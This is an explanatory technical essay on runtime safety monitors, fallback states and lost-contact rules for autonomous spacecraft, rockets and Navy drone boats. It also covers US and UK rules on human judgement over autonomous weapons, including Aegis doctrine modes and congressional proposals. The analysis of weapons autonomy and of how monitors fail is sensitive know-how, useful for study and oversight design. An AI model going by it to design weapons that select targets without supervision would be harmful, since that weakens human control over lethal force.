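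If the gap closes at 1 metre per second, the margin becomes 20 + 100 + 2 = 122 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The monitor would have to act at 152 metres, which is farther out than the last hold point, so no monitor setting can make the inspection safe against such a target.

Wide margins have a drawback too, because the backup takes over when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in the switching rules. Rules that engineers work out in advance are quick to apply during operation, but they become overcautious if the engineers underestimate the range of states from which the backup can still recover.

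### What the Pentagon's guidebook admits

The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance partly because it lets testers try riskier behaviour without losing the vehicle. Its guidebook describes a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to steer the system to a safe condition. According to the guidebook, the wrapper also makes the system more complex, uses computing power and needs its own testing.

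The most serious difficulty on the list is working out where the boundary is and checking it in real time. A single distance was enough in the satellite example only because the speed was fixed. In reality, the safe distance depends on position and velocity in three dimensions, which is six numbers, not counting fuel or the target's rotation. If engineers divided each of the six into 100 steps, they would have a trillion combinations to label as safe or unsafe. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted position and check that the satellite stays clear, but the onboard computer has to finish this calculation in time.

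Some limits have no measurable boundary. A monitor can check a distance, but it can't check whether a satellite has found the right target, and a monitor on a Patriot battery couldn't have detected that the missile on the crew's screen was actually a Tornado aircraft. The guidebook lists ethics among the problems that runtime assurance helps with, because a monitor can enforce constraints defined beforehand. This seems optimistic, since the hard part of most ethical constraints is recognising when they apply.

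### DART

In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft (not the later asteroid-impact mission of the same name) collided with MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite, despite having a collision-avoidance system. DART was supposed to fly up to the satellite and manoeuvre around it without help. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the designers gave it no means of receiving commands, which they considered in keeping with a demonstration of autonomy. Ground operators noticed navigation problems during the first eight hours and later saw it using far too much fuel, but they could do nothing about either.

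DART's software kept a running estimate of its position and speed and compared this with measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, so each new estimate also became wrong, and the software reset itself about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. The ispace lander's software later discarded the measurement instead, but neither approach is safe in general.

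The requirements had called for software that could tolerate an error of 2 metres per second. Pre-launch simulations missed the problem because they modelled a receiver that measured speed perfectly. Shortly before launch, the team also changed how much weight the software gave to its own estimate and, under schedule pressure, did not test the change properly. The resets would have stopped with the original setting.

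Near the target, MUBLCOM, a laser sensor was supposed to take over. It gave only the direction to MUBLCOM until DART passed through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius and 200 metres behind the target. Passing through the sphere would trigger the distance measurements, but DART missed it by less than 2 metres. After that, DART could aim at MUBLCOM accurately but had no reliable measure of its distance.

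DART's collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system and so had the same errors. At the moment of impact, DART was approaching its target at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. The sensor error *e* in the margin formula was therefore about 130 metres, which no reasonable margin would have covered. With a correct distance, the system might have prevented the collision. If DART's speed was steady, it was still about 125 metres from the target when the system activated, moving at walking pace.

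MUBLCOM restarted itself and resumed operating. Almost four minutes after the collision, DART calculated that its fuel was nearly gone, although about 30% was left, and began its planned retirement.

NASA's investigators found that the engineers had analysed what would happen if a navigation component stopped working, but not if it kept working badly. They recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision-avoidance sensing completely independent of the main navigation sensors. The recommendation applies to any monitor, because a monitor that relies on the same wrong reading as the system it supervises provides no independent check.

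### Rules for destroying a rocket

Large rockets carry explosives so that they can be destroyed before they fly into a populated area. For decades, a safety officer watched each launch and decided whether to set them off. In 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew from Cape Canaveral with onboard software making that decision, the first launch with no person standing by to trigger the explosives, according to O'Callaghan in the magazine *Aerospace America*.

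People still decide what justifies destroying the rocket, but they write those rules before launch, and the software applies them to the rocket's measured position and speed. A NASA official told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while the software takes milliseconds. The software also keeps working after the rocket has passed over the horizon, where ground stations can't receive its signals. This is one of the stronger cases for taking a decision away from people during operation, because an officer with five seconds could do little more than apply rules that people had months to write.

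Starship's first full flight, in April 2023, showed that a correct decision may not be enough if the hardware is too slow to carry it out. The rocket left its planned path and the software issued the destruct command. On launch day, the Federal Aviation Administration relayed SpaceX's report that the system had "activated as intended" (SpacePolicyOnline, *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD*, 2023). But the rocket kept tumbling in one piece before it broke up, for 40 seconds according to O'Callaghan and nearly a minute according to Elon Musk, cited in Fortune (2023). Musk blamed explosives that took too long to rupture the tanks, and thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped break the rocket apart.

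The monitor and its rules seem to have worked, but the backup was too weak. In the margin formula, *t* has to include the time until the action takes effect, not just the time until the computer sends the command. A rocket moving at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in 40 seconds. The delay hurt nobody because Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico.

In the US, Part 450 of the federal launch regulations, which the FAA issued in 2020, requires operators to set limits that allow for the delay between a rule being broken and the abort system activating, and for the possible loss of the data needed to apply the rule. The limits must also not trigger the rocket's destruction when that would endanger the public more than letting it fly on. Where a stray rocket could cause enough casualties, the onboard abort system must be 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. Proving this through trials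 alone would take about 3,000 successful activations in a row, so most of the evidence has to come from design analysis and component tests.

After a failure, the operator must also find the causes and correct them. The FAA (2023) accepted a list of 63 corrective actions for Starship, including more analysis and testing of the flight-safety system, and required SpaceX to show before the next launch that it had carried them out. SpaceX said it had upgraded that system.

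### Choosing a fallback state

The fallback state is the condition a system enters when it is not allowed to continue or cannot. Designers need one that the system can reach despite whatever has just broken, that does little harm to anyone nearby, and that lasts until help comes. In *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018) use "time to criticality" to mean how long a problem can continue without human intervention before it seriously affects operations. They studied a spacecraft that waits empty in orbit while its crew is on Mars, and concluded that designers can lengthen this time, for example by simplifying the connections between subsystems. A week is long enough for almost any controller to respond, but a fallback state with a time to criticality of ten minutes needs a second fallback.

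Stopping is the obvious and often a good response for a machine on the ground, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight, and a satellite that switches off its thrusters keeps moving. Destroying a rocket can also be the wrong choice, depending on where it is. In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket went off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village, killing six people by the official count and possibly hundreds. A retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that Chinese officials had chosen not to destroy it because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

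### The US Navy's drone boats

In the summer of 2025, the US Navy had three incidents off California with small uncrewed boats it was testing. The incidents show how much a fallback depends on its surroundings.

On 23 June a support boat was towing one of them, a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) made by BlackSea, out of a harbour. The drone's engine was in neutral and its autonomy was off. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock, and the autonomy software came on. One of the software's rules was to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, but the drone was tied to the support boat. The drone sped off, swerved from side to side on its rope and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain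 into the water. It then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and he had no way to take control of it. Another captain put his own boat between them, and a third pulled the man out of the water.

The keep-away rule was itself a safety limit, but it relied on the boat being free to move. Under tow the boat was not free to move, so it could not satisfy the rule. The lock was the only protection against this conflict, and one mistaken message removed it.

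The following month, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone hit the idle boat's side, flew over its deck and landed in the water beyond, according to Jeans, a Reuters reporter. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the first boat as immobile and adrift and the second as approaching at high speed. Whether the designers had chosen stopping as the response to this fault is not public, but either way a stopped boat relies on other vessels to avoid it.

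In August 2025, a worldwide failure of SpaceX's Starlink network cut the link to two dozen drone boats and left them stopped on the water for almost an hour, Reuters reported in April 2026 from internal Navy documents. Nobody reported any damage. Stopping was good enough in a test area with no threat nearby, but an enemy who could cause the same failure would have had two dozen stationary targets. Tests in April 2025 had already shown that Starlink struggled to carry the data for many vehicles at once, so the Navy had some warning.

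The clearest changes followed the June accident. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that the team had halted work for a safety review and was adding procedures. Manson writes that the boats also gained a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and that rival companies were to share safety lessons. The button is probably the most useful change, because a mistaken message from the dock can't operate it. Giving the towboat's captain a way to cut the drone's engine would have helped even more.

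The response to the other two incidents is harder to assess. Jeans reports that the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, and put the Navy office that buys such boats under review. Neither step changes what a boat does when it stalls or loses its link. The boats have since done more ambitious work. Novelly (2026) reports in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* that a boat from Saronic, BlackSea's rival, rescued a downed helicopter crew. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* that the GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise.

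### When the link goes silent

A lost-contact rule has to define how long a silence counts as lost contact, what the system may finish first, where it then goes and how long it waits there. People on the ground need to know the rule by heart because, once the link is down, it is their only information about what the machine is doing, and they may have to move other traffic out of its way.

Silence is poor evidence of what went wrong. In May 2017 controllers lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes into its flight, and a safety officer destroyed it. The company later found that a programming error in ground equipment had cut off the data. The officer was still right to act, since a rocket that nobody can track might be heading anywhere. But the example shows what a strict rule costs, and why a project should test its ground equipment as carefully as the vehicle. (Weapons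 need stricter rules, because a weapon that loses contact may already have chosen a target.)

A boat that loses its link can often respond more gently, in stages. It could hold its position for a few minutes in case the link returns, then move slowly to an agreed place away from traffic, with its lights on and broadcasting its position by radio. Both steps need navigation that works without the link. If navigation has failed too, stopping may be the best option, and the people running the test have to keep other boats away.

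### The inspection satellite's monitor and retreat

The inspection satellite navigates with cameras and a laser rangefinder, and glare could cause errors in both. Its monitor therefore has a small radar, which sunlight doesn't affect, as well as its own processor and battery. The radar measures the distance and rough direction to the nearest part of the target that it can detect. At 38 metres, the monitor overrides the navigation software and starts a retreat. It does the same if the radar gives no reading for five seconds while the satellite is within 100 metres of the target. This will cause some unnecessary retreats, but it would be worse to assume the distance is safe when there is no reading.

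The monitor isn't fully independent. A thin solar panel seen edge-on may reflect too little for the radar to detect, so the team has to add an entry to the assumption register and test the radar against a model of the target. The monitor also uses the same thrusters as the rest of the system, so the retreat has to stay safe if those thrusters fail.

A circle 50 metres from the target is a poor place for a satellite to go dead. With the thrusters off, gravity will carry the satellite round the circle once per orbit only if its speed is exactly right. An error of one millimetre per second along the orbit shifts the whole circle by about 17 metres each lap, so a dead satellite could come within 30 metres of the target on its second lap.

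The team can choose a path that spirals around the line of the target's orbit. A small speed error then shifts the spiral along that line, so the satellite passes around the target instead of hitting it. If the path stays 50 metres from the line, the satellite's distance from the target varies between 50 and about 110 metres, so some pictures lose detail.

To retreat, the satellite still pushes directly away from the target first. It then pushes along the orbit, which makes the coil drift away from the target permanently. If the thrusters fail before the first push or between the two, the satellite should still be on a path that goes around the target. The pushes also shift the coil sideways, so the team has to simulate a failure at every point to confirm that the path still goes around the target. The coil doesn't protect the satellite if the target leaves its orbit just as the thrusters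 fail, and the mission director has to accept that risk in writing.

Because the satellite spends most of each orbit out of contact, its lost-contact rule counts missed contacts, not minutes of silence.

| What happens | Fallback |
|---|---|
| One contact is missed at a hold point | Wait for the next contact |
| Two contacts in a row are missed at a hold point | Retreat, then keep listening |
| A contact is missed while circling | Finish the circle, then back away to 1 kilometre as planned |
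| The navigation computer restarts within 100 metres of the target | The monitor orders a retreat |
| The monitor itself fails | The navigation software orders a retreat |
| The thrusters fail while circling | Stay on the coil and send the position at every contact, so that controllers can warn the target's owner |

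## How military rules decide when a weapon may act

The ConOps for an armed system has to settle everything the inspection satellite's does, and also when the machine may use force. In the United States, its writers start from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that binds the department's own staff but is not a law. The department first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which adds that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The directive supplies its own definitions:

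- An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets for the operator, and steer itself to the chosen one.

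A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. If an officer sees a column of tanks on a screen and launches a homing missile at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If she instead sends a drone to search a valley for an hour and attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, even though she chose the valley, the search time and the model.

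### The directive doesn't require a human in the loop

The Pentagon's directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It defines a class of weapons that fire without a person approving the shot, and sets out a procedure for approving those weapons. Many people believe the directive does have this requirement, and a Pentagon official said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

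The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." They can exercise that judgment before the weapon sets off. The officer with the search drone does so when she decides that the valley holds enemy tanks and no farmers on tractors. The official may be right about how American forces work today, but they could change that practice without amending the directive.

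The directive doesn't define "appropriate". This is partly sensible, because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a city need different amounts of deliberation. But the rule can't be tested until somebody defines the word for a particular weapon, and the ConOps is the natural place to do that. The right-hand column below is invented.

| Subject | What the directive requires | What the search drone's ConOps could state |
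|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of it | The commander approves each search, using pictures of the valley less than an hour old |
| Time and area | The attack stays within limits that match the commander's intentions | One hour, inside a marked box of 4 by 10 kilometres |
| Reaching a limit | The weapon ends the attack or gets further input from an operator | The drone leaves the box and circles over an empty field, where it may ask for more time |
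| Lost link | No separate rule | The drone starts no new attack, and breaks off any attack with more than five seconds to go |
| Failures | Design and testing keep their probability and consequences low | A maximum rate of attacks on the wrong object, in tests with tractors, decoys and wrecks |
| Switching off | Trained operators have clear procedures for it | A recall button, which the drone must acknowledge within two seconds |

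The row on lost links is the most likely to surprise readers of the 2012 directive. That version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing its own targets if it lost contact. The 2023 text drops that sentence and mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure. The practical difference is probably small, because a weapon designed to choose targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and would normally need special approval. But designers now have to work this out from the definitions. They also have to notice that a weapon out of contact can't get operator input, so when it reaches a limit, its only permitted response is to end the attack.

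"Ending the attack" needs its own definition. A drone can fly away, but a missile two seconds from impact may only be able to miss its target, so somebody has to decide what it should hit instead.

The department also says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for an army, but the directive doesn't specify the acceptable level either.

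### Testing, training and senior review

NOTUS writes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. It contains few details, but it does require realistic tests against opponents who adapt, checks that AI components are robust, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. After fielding, any change to the software means checking that the safety features still work. Testers also look for new operating states and for changes in how the system moves between them, which may mean testing the whole system again. A ConOps that lists the modes, and who may switch between them, gives the testers their starting point. (The Pentagon's test guidebook covers the methods.)

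The armed services must certify that operators have learned what the system can do and how to exercise judgement in using it. The display must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Patriot crews in 2003 also had training and a display, so how much certification helps depends on the quality of the training.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The officials check the limits on time and area, the risk to anyone who isn't a target, the test plans or results, and a legal review.

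An approved weapon needs a new review if there is a substantial change to its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment, or to the enemy's expected countermeasures. A similar rule would have helped ispace, which moved its Moon landing to a crater without revisiting the settings of its altitude filter. The rule works only if someone recognises that a change is substantial, which is easier when the ConOps states the original environment precisely.

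### Which weapons are exempt

The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines. Four kinds of system fall under the directive but don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against attacks that are too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one
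- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The second and third exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel" (equipment), so an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs the review. But a crewed aircraft is also equipment, so the restriction does little to protect the people inside. The second exemption describes defensive systems like Patriot, which killed three friendly airmen in 2003. These systems have the strongest case for being allowed to act quickly, but they have also made some of the best-documented mistakes.

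The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so project staff must document that use before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in any other way. The ConOps section on purpose and users therefore has legal weight within the department.

The early-warning satellite that defends itself when an enemy jams its link is exempt from senior review if it responds by jamming the approaching spacecraft. If it fires something instead, it might qualify under the third exemption, but only while an operator can stop it, and the enemy's jamming has cut the operator off. A ConOps that relies on this exemption has to state what happens when supervision ends.

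When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the rules on judgement, testing and training. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. A short campaign could end before the committees are told.

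### How an Aegis commander delegates in advance

Navies had to solve this problem long before the directive existed. A missile flying 5 metres above the sea comes over the horizon of a radar mounted at 15 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second it arrives in 84 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 28. A practised crew might detect one missile, discuss it and approve a shot in 84 seconds, but it can't do so for ten missiles at once, or reliably for one missile in 28 seconds.

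On US Navy ships with the Aegis air-defence system, the commander therefore makes part of the decision beforehand, through *doctrine statements*. Each is a rule that describes a kind of threat, using features such as its speed, height, direction and response to a friendly radio query, and sets how the system should treat anything that fits. Scharre describes four modes in *Army of None*:

| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person does |
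|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and supports the crew | Directs the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit a threat that fits the doctrine | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still take an action before it fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that fits the doctrine | Can stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the person *on* the loop, and the commander chooses when to activate it. The crew can also turn a physical key that prevents any missile from launching, regardless of the software's output. The Navy's drone boats got a button for a similar purpose only after one of them capsized a support boat.

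A hypothetical doctrine statement might cover any object within 20 kilometres, below 100 metres, heading for the ship at more than 250 metres per second, and not answering the friendly query. A lawyer or another officer can examine the statement weeks before anyone is in danger. But it would also cover a damaged friendly jet returning low and fast with a dead transponder, so it rests on the assumption that no friendly aircraft will approach that way. The assumption register should include this assumption, a signpost such as a distress call from a friendly aircraft, and the name of the officer who would then take the ship out of Auto-Special.

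Aegis is a detailed example of what the directive's "appropriate levels" can look like in practice. People use their judgement when they word the statement, choose the mode and decide to activate it, and they have the short time before impact to stop a mistake. Keeping the last decision with the crew isn't always safer. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which had Aegis, decided for themselves to fire at what turned out to be an airliner.

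This method suits the open sea, where few things fly low and fast towards a warship. The search drone would need a similar rule to tell a tank from a tractor under a tarpaulin, and the features that distinguish them are much harder to write down.

### The update that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

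The memorandum gives few clues about what will change. It calls for faster adoption of AI, respect for the chain of command, and systems that are "controllable", which it defines as letting people monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. It doesn't mention human judgement. It also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge. To meet that requirement, a ConOps would have to list everyone who can stop or change the software, including its supplier.

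That clause follows a dispute with suppliers. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it.

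Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last update as a Pentagon official, was less worried about this one because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would rather see Congress write the human role into law.

### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and require that autonomous weapons:

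- allow human operators to supervise them, and give those operators adequate monitoring data
- include ways to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that enable manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The committee also wanted a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and a ban on using these technologies to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase associated with Senator Mark Kelly. His provision aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

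Liang presents these requirements as an attempt to explain what human judgement means, while NOTUS complains that the bill doesn't detail what it would look like. Both are partly right, because the list covers the equipment a person needs to judge but doesn't set how much time or information she must have. The record of target selection and the repository may be the most useful parts, because they would let people learn from near misses that would otherwise be known only within one unit. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

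The House committee's June version was less specific and required the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updated the directive. The House and Senate both released new versions on 8 December, and differences remain, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). However, Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, describes the House committee's text as final. In that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading on procurement or on research and testing mentions human judgement or an incident repository, though such provisions could be in another part of the bill. A ConOps shouldn't rely on them until Congress passes the bill, but keeping the records now would cost little compared with adding them to a finished weapon.

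The House text keeps a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", now section 226. An earlier House proposal told the Navy to certify that the drone boats it buys can function when communications are denied or degraded, according to Defense One (2026). The Starlink failure that left two dozen drone boats stopped on the water shows why. But "function" could mean anything from holding position to continuing an attack. If the boats are armed and both the House's autonomy requirements and the Senate's supervision rules become law, the ConOps has to reconcile them. One way is to let a boat that has lost contact navigate, avoid collisions and return home, but not choose a target.

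### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, applies to AI across British defence, not only in weapons, and turns a set of ethical principles into duties for project teams. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site.

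JSP 936 is useful for a ConOps because it requires teams to write down what the AI is for and the context in which people will use it. Teams must then assess the risks of that use and manage them throughout the system's life. In the American directive, intended use mainly determines whether a weapon needs the senior review, while the British approach makes it the basis for judging whether the AI is dependable. A model that works well for sorting photographs may be unfit for choosing which buildings to photograph.

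Britain's JSP 936 covers a program that recommends targets to a planner, because the program is AI, even if it isn't part of any weapon. The American directive clearly covers a weapon that selects targets with simple hand-written rules, but whether JSP 936 also covers it depends on what counts as AI.

### The dispute over human control

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the American directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgement is or who will determine it. It also criticises the 2023 text for replacing "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that this only followed the department's style guide. The first criticism is much stronger. The Pentagon argues, correctly, that no single level of control suits every weapon, but this only justifies leaving the level out of the directive. The ConOps still has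 to state who judges, when, with what information, and how long that judgement stays valid.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example to places without civilians. It would also require that people be able to supervise the weapons and intervene in time. It argues that the laws of war require the user to judge the effects of an attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

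In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN group that discusses autonomous weapons, The Cove reports. A year later, negotiators removed from the draft UN rules a requirement that a human check the target, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN, which attributes the weakening to the United States and Russia (*США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ*, 2026).

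Under the Red Cross's rules, a ConOps would contain limits that no commander could raise. The officer could still let her drone operate for an hour in one valley, but not for a day across a province, and she couldn't use it at all where people lived. Opponents of a treaty can fairly object that compliance would be hard to verify, because the same drone may be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on a software setting. But difficulty checking on other countries is a weaker reason for a country not to set such limits for itself.

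Other critics think the rules judge autonomy by the wrong part of the system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects its targets, even if software found and ranked them all. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes updating the definitions without replacing them.

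NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If twenty officers had shared the approvals and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per attack, enough to check something. Two officers would have had under three minutes each. In both cases, it would be true that a human approved every target. Early in the war, the United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility in its data, reportedly because the data was out of date. That account does not show that software chose the school, and a person working from the same label might well have approved the strike.

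If CSIS is right, the ConOps has to cover the whole path from sensor to strike. It would require each target to come with the source and date of its data and a record of what the software left out as well as what it recommended. It would also limit how many approvals each officer may give per hour. This seems worth doing even if the directive never counts the software as a weapon.

Another argument for speed is that a cheap drone can kill a soldier while a better defence waits for approval. Reviewers rarely have to answer for such deaths, which matter as much as those caused by faulty weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that, according to its spokesperson, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force refuses to put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat it faces moves fast.

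However, a supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base is already exempt from the directive's senior review. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth's November guidance instead targets lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons. Removing human judgement from the directive would do little to shorten those approvals. A ConOps can take the argument seriously by recording the expected harm from waiting beside the expected harm from a mistaken shot, and by having commanders approve doctrine statements before an attack, as Aegis crews do.

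Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command will test how well building weapons quickly fits with reviewing them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations and describes its mission as quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The 2023 directive assigns the duties of designing, testing and certifying training to the armed services, the defence agencies and one existing command, Special Operations. If the new command gets its planned "service-like authorities", the updated directive will have to give it those duties too, or its weapons could arrive without anyone clearly responsible for them.

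### An expiry time for the inspection satellite

The inspection satellite is unarmed, so the directive doesn't apply to it. The directive's rule on time and area is still worth borrowing, because the satellite's permissions currently have no expiry time. A controller approves the final approach because the target looks steady in pictures a few minutes old. If the satellite then spends an hour correcting a thruster problem before it sets off, those pictures will be more than an hour old and the target may no longer be steady.

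The team therefore adds two time limits to that permission. The satellite must leave the 100-metre hold point within two minutes of receiving permission, or the permission lapses and it stays where it is. It must then reach 50 metres within 20 minutes of leaving, slightly more than the 17 it needs, or retreat. It also has to stay inside a corridor 10 metres wide on the way in.

A satellite that can do all this could also jam its target's radio or push the target out of orbit, with fairly small changes to its equipment. Either change would make the satellite a weapon system under the directive. If it chose its own targets, the jamming version would be exempt from senior review, but the pushing version would normally need that review. The target's owner can't tell from the approach which version is coming, so the agency should send the owner the limits and the planned path before the satellite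 leaves its first hold point.

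## Testing the failure paths and keeping the document true

The inspection satellite's ConOps now has rules for permissions, retreats and missed contacts, but nobody has tested them. Testers can turn each written failure path into a test by specifying the starting condition, the fault to inject, the expected response, and a pass criterion that any two people would apply the same way.

### A complete test case

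One of the paths that the team found with STPA is a stored permission that reaches the satellite after it has retreated.

| Part of the test | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting condition | The satellite is waiting at the 100-metre hold point with a steady target, working cameras and enough fuel. The contact has one minute left. |
| Injected fault | The controller sends permission, and the testers cut the link before it arrives. During the gap they move the simulated target 6 metres from its predicted position, which triggers a retreat. The ground station sends the stored permission as soon as the next contact begins. |
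| Expected response | The satellite rejects the permission, stays away from the target and reports the reason to the controller. |
| Pass criterion | In all 50 runs, the satellite makes no move to approach, its predicted path stays more than 30 metres from the target for two orbits, and the rejection appears on the controller's screen within 10 seconds. |

The 50 runs should differ in their timing. In some, the target should move just as the stored permission arrives, because software often goes wrong when two things happen at once. The testers also need a run in which the controller sends a fresh, valid permission after the retreat and the satellite obeys it. Otherwise a satellite with a broken receiver would pass. The test also has to use the real ground station software, since a simplified version might not store messages at all.

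Leaving out the target's movement exposes a mistake in the ConOps itself. The satellite has no reason to retreat, so it waits, and the rule about retreats doesn't apply when the stored permission arrives. The permission lapses two minutes after the satellite *receives* it, so the satellite sets off using a decision that is nearly an hour and a half old, without breaking any rule. The team can fix this by counting the two minutes from when the controller sends the permission, which requires a time stamp on each message and synchronized clocks. They would find this mistake while writing the test, before running it.

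### Wrong decisions that raise no error

The Department of Defense recommends this kind of work, which it calls "failure path testing". Its testers feed the software invalid or random inputs, cut network connections, use up memory, and make two processes compete for the same data. They then check whether the software logs the error, recovers, or carries on with fewer functions. The department wants these tests automated where possible, so engineers can repeat them after every change to the code.

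Almost everything on the department's list is an ordinary software fault that could also occur in a payroll system. Spacecraft need tests for these faults, but such tests reveal little about wrong decisions made with high confidence. Suppose the satellite's software reports that a slowly tumbling target is steady. The pictures are valid and nothing crashes, so the software has no error to handle. Testers can catch the mistake only if they know the target's true motion from another source. For example, they could turn a full-size model of the target at a measured speed under a bright lamp.

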